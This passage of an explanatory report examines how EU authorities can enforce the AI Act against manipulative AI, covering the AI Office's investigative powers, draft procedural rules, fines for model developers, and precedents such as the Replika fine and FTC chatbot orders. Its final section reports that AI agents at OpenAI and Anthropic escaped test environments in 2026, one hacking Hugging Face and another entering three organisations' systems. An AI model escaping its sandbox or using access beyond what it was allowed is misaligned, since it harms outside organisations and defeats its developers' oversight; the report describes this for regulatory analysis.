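The AI Office can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. If it ignores a formal decision, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €3.65 billion, that would be up to €500,000 a day.

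Before deciding that a company has broken the rules, the AI Office must send it preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. Such a deal could protect customers sooner than a long dispute, but it would not settle whether the conduct had broken the ban, and other companies would learn less from it.

The Commission published draft rules for these proceedings on 12 October 2026. The AI Office has five years from the end of a continuing breach to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that six kinds of investigative step would each restart this period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies would see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. This protects business secrets, but the engineers who know the system best could not check an auditor's analysis themselves.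 The Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of 2026. The rules would not cover the savings assistant or general-purpose models as such.

#### The Commission and general-purpose models

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the separate duties of model developers by demanding documents, evaluating models directly or through independent experts, and restricting a model's access to the EU market. Refusing an information request can by itself lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

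The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission's *Article 101* page specifies that the developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. This is less than half the percentage for a banned practice, but a developer could be fined for failing to assess the risk of manipulation properly even if its model had never manipulated anyone. The evidence would be the developer's evaluations and risk reports. The auditor's trial of the savings assistant would be of little use unless it revealed a problem that the developer should have found.

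It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough people for this. The experts who wanted a safety unit of 100 people were considering only its work on models, and the 2026 amendments have since also given it many AI systems to supervise. The amendments require it to have adequate resources but set no figure and leave funding to the normal budget process. They also let it borrow investigators from national authorities and recover enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. A well-organised file matters more when the authority has few people to read it.

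### What authorities have enforced so far

As of early December 2026, no public report describes an authority finding a breach of Article 5(1)(a) or (b). The Future of Privacy Forum wrote early in the year that nobody had announced enforcement of any of the Act's bans. Fines for banned practices have been possible since August 2025, but the Act's rules on market surveillance have applied only since August 2026, and investigations can stay confidential for months. The lack of cases is therefore weak evidence that companies are complying.

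Authorities have acted against chatbots under other laws, mostly with evidence that was easier to collect than a measured effect on people's decisions.

#### Replika and other Italian cases

The nearest European case concerns Replika, an AI companion app. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked it in February 2023 and fined its US operator, Luka, €5 million in April 2025. The Garante found that Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy notice, and had no system for checking ages even though it claimed to exclude minors.

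The Garante relied on the privacy notice, press reports, app store reviews and its own tests. When it opened an account in 2023, the app asked for a name, an email address and a gender but did not check the user's age or block people who said they were children. Later checks found that the age controls Luka had added were still deficient.

The Garante didn't need to run an experiment or show that Replika had made anyone emotionally dependent. The case is a good model for an auditor with little money, who can often establish a breach of data protection law in a few days. But it is a poor precedent for Article 5, because an app could fix its privacy notice and age checks and still manipulate its adult users.

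The Italian Competition Authority has used consumer law to investigate three chatbot companies, DeepSeek, Mistral and the operator of NOVA AI, over false or misleading output (hallucinations). In DeepSeek's case, the authority examined whether the company had warned users clearly enough, which an official could check by opening the app. All three investigations ended with commitments from the companies and no finding of a breach. They show that a consumer authority can get a chatbot company to change its practices without proving significant harm.

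#### Companion chatbots in the United States

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's operator, to explain how they test their companion chatbots for harm to children and how they earn money from users' engagement. The orders were part of a study, and the FTC did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. But it asked for much of what belongs in an influence file, such as test results from before and after release, complaints, and measures to reduce harm.

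Earlier that year the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Department of Justice, saying its investigation had uncovered alleged risks to young users. The FTC did not publish the complaint, so outsiders can't assess the evidence.

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and her complaint quoted his conversations with the chatbot at length. Transcripts like these can be strong evidence of what a system said, but at trial the company would have disputed what the boy would have done without the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

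#### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's best-known inquiries under the AI Act concern break-ins by AI agents rather than manipulation. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments. OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's model gained access to the systems of three organisations.

The first evidence came from the companies' own disclosures. According to press reports summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies then voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent requests for information. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that its first requests to developers covered security, external evaluation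 and how they monitor the use of their models.

By 6 December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings. It had only sent the requests and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could begin in December or January. The companies may argue that the AI Act exempts research, since both incidents happened during testing. The Commission could answer that the incidents show the companies failed to assess risk.

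That argument would not help the bank, because its assistant has been talking to customers all along. The AI Office wasn't satisfied with the documents the two companies had chosen to hand over. Similarly, an authority that received only the savings assistant's policies and a favourable summary of the trial would probably ask for the logs as well.
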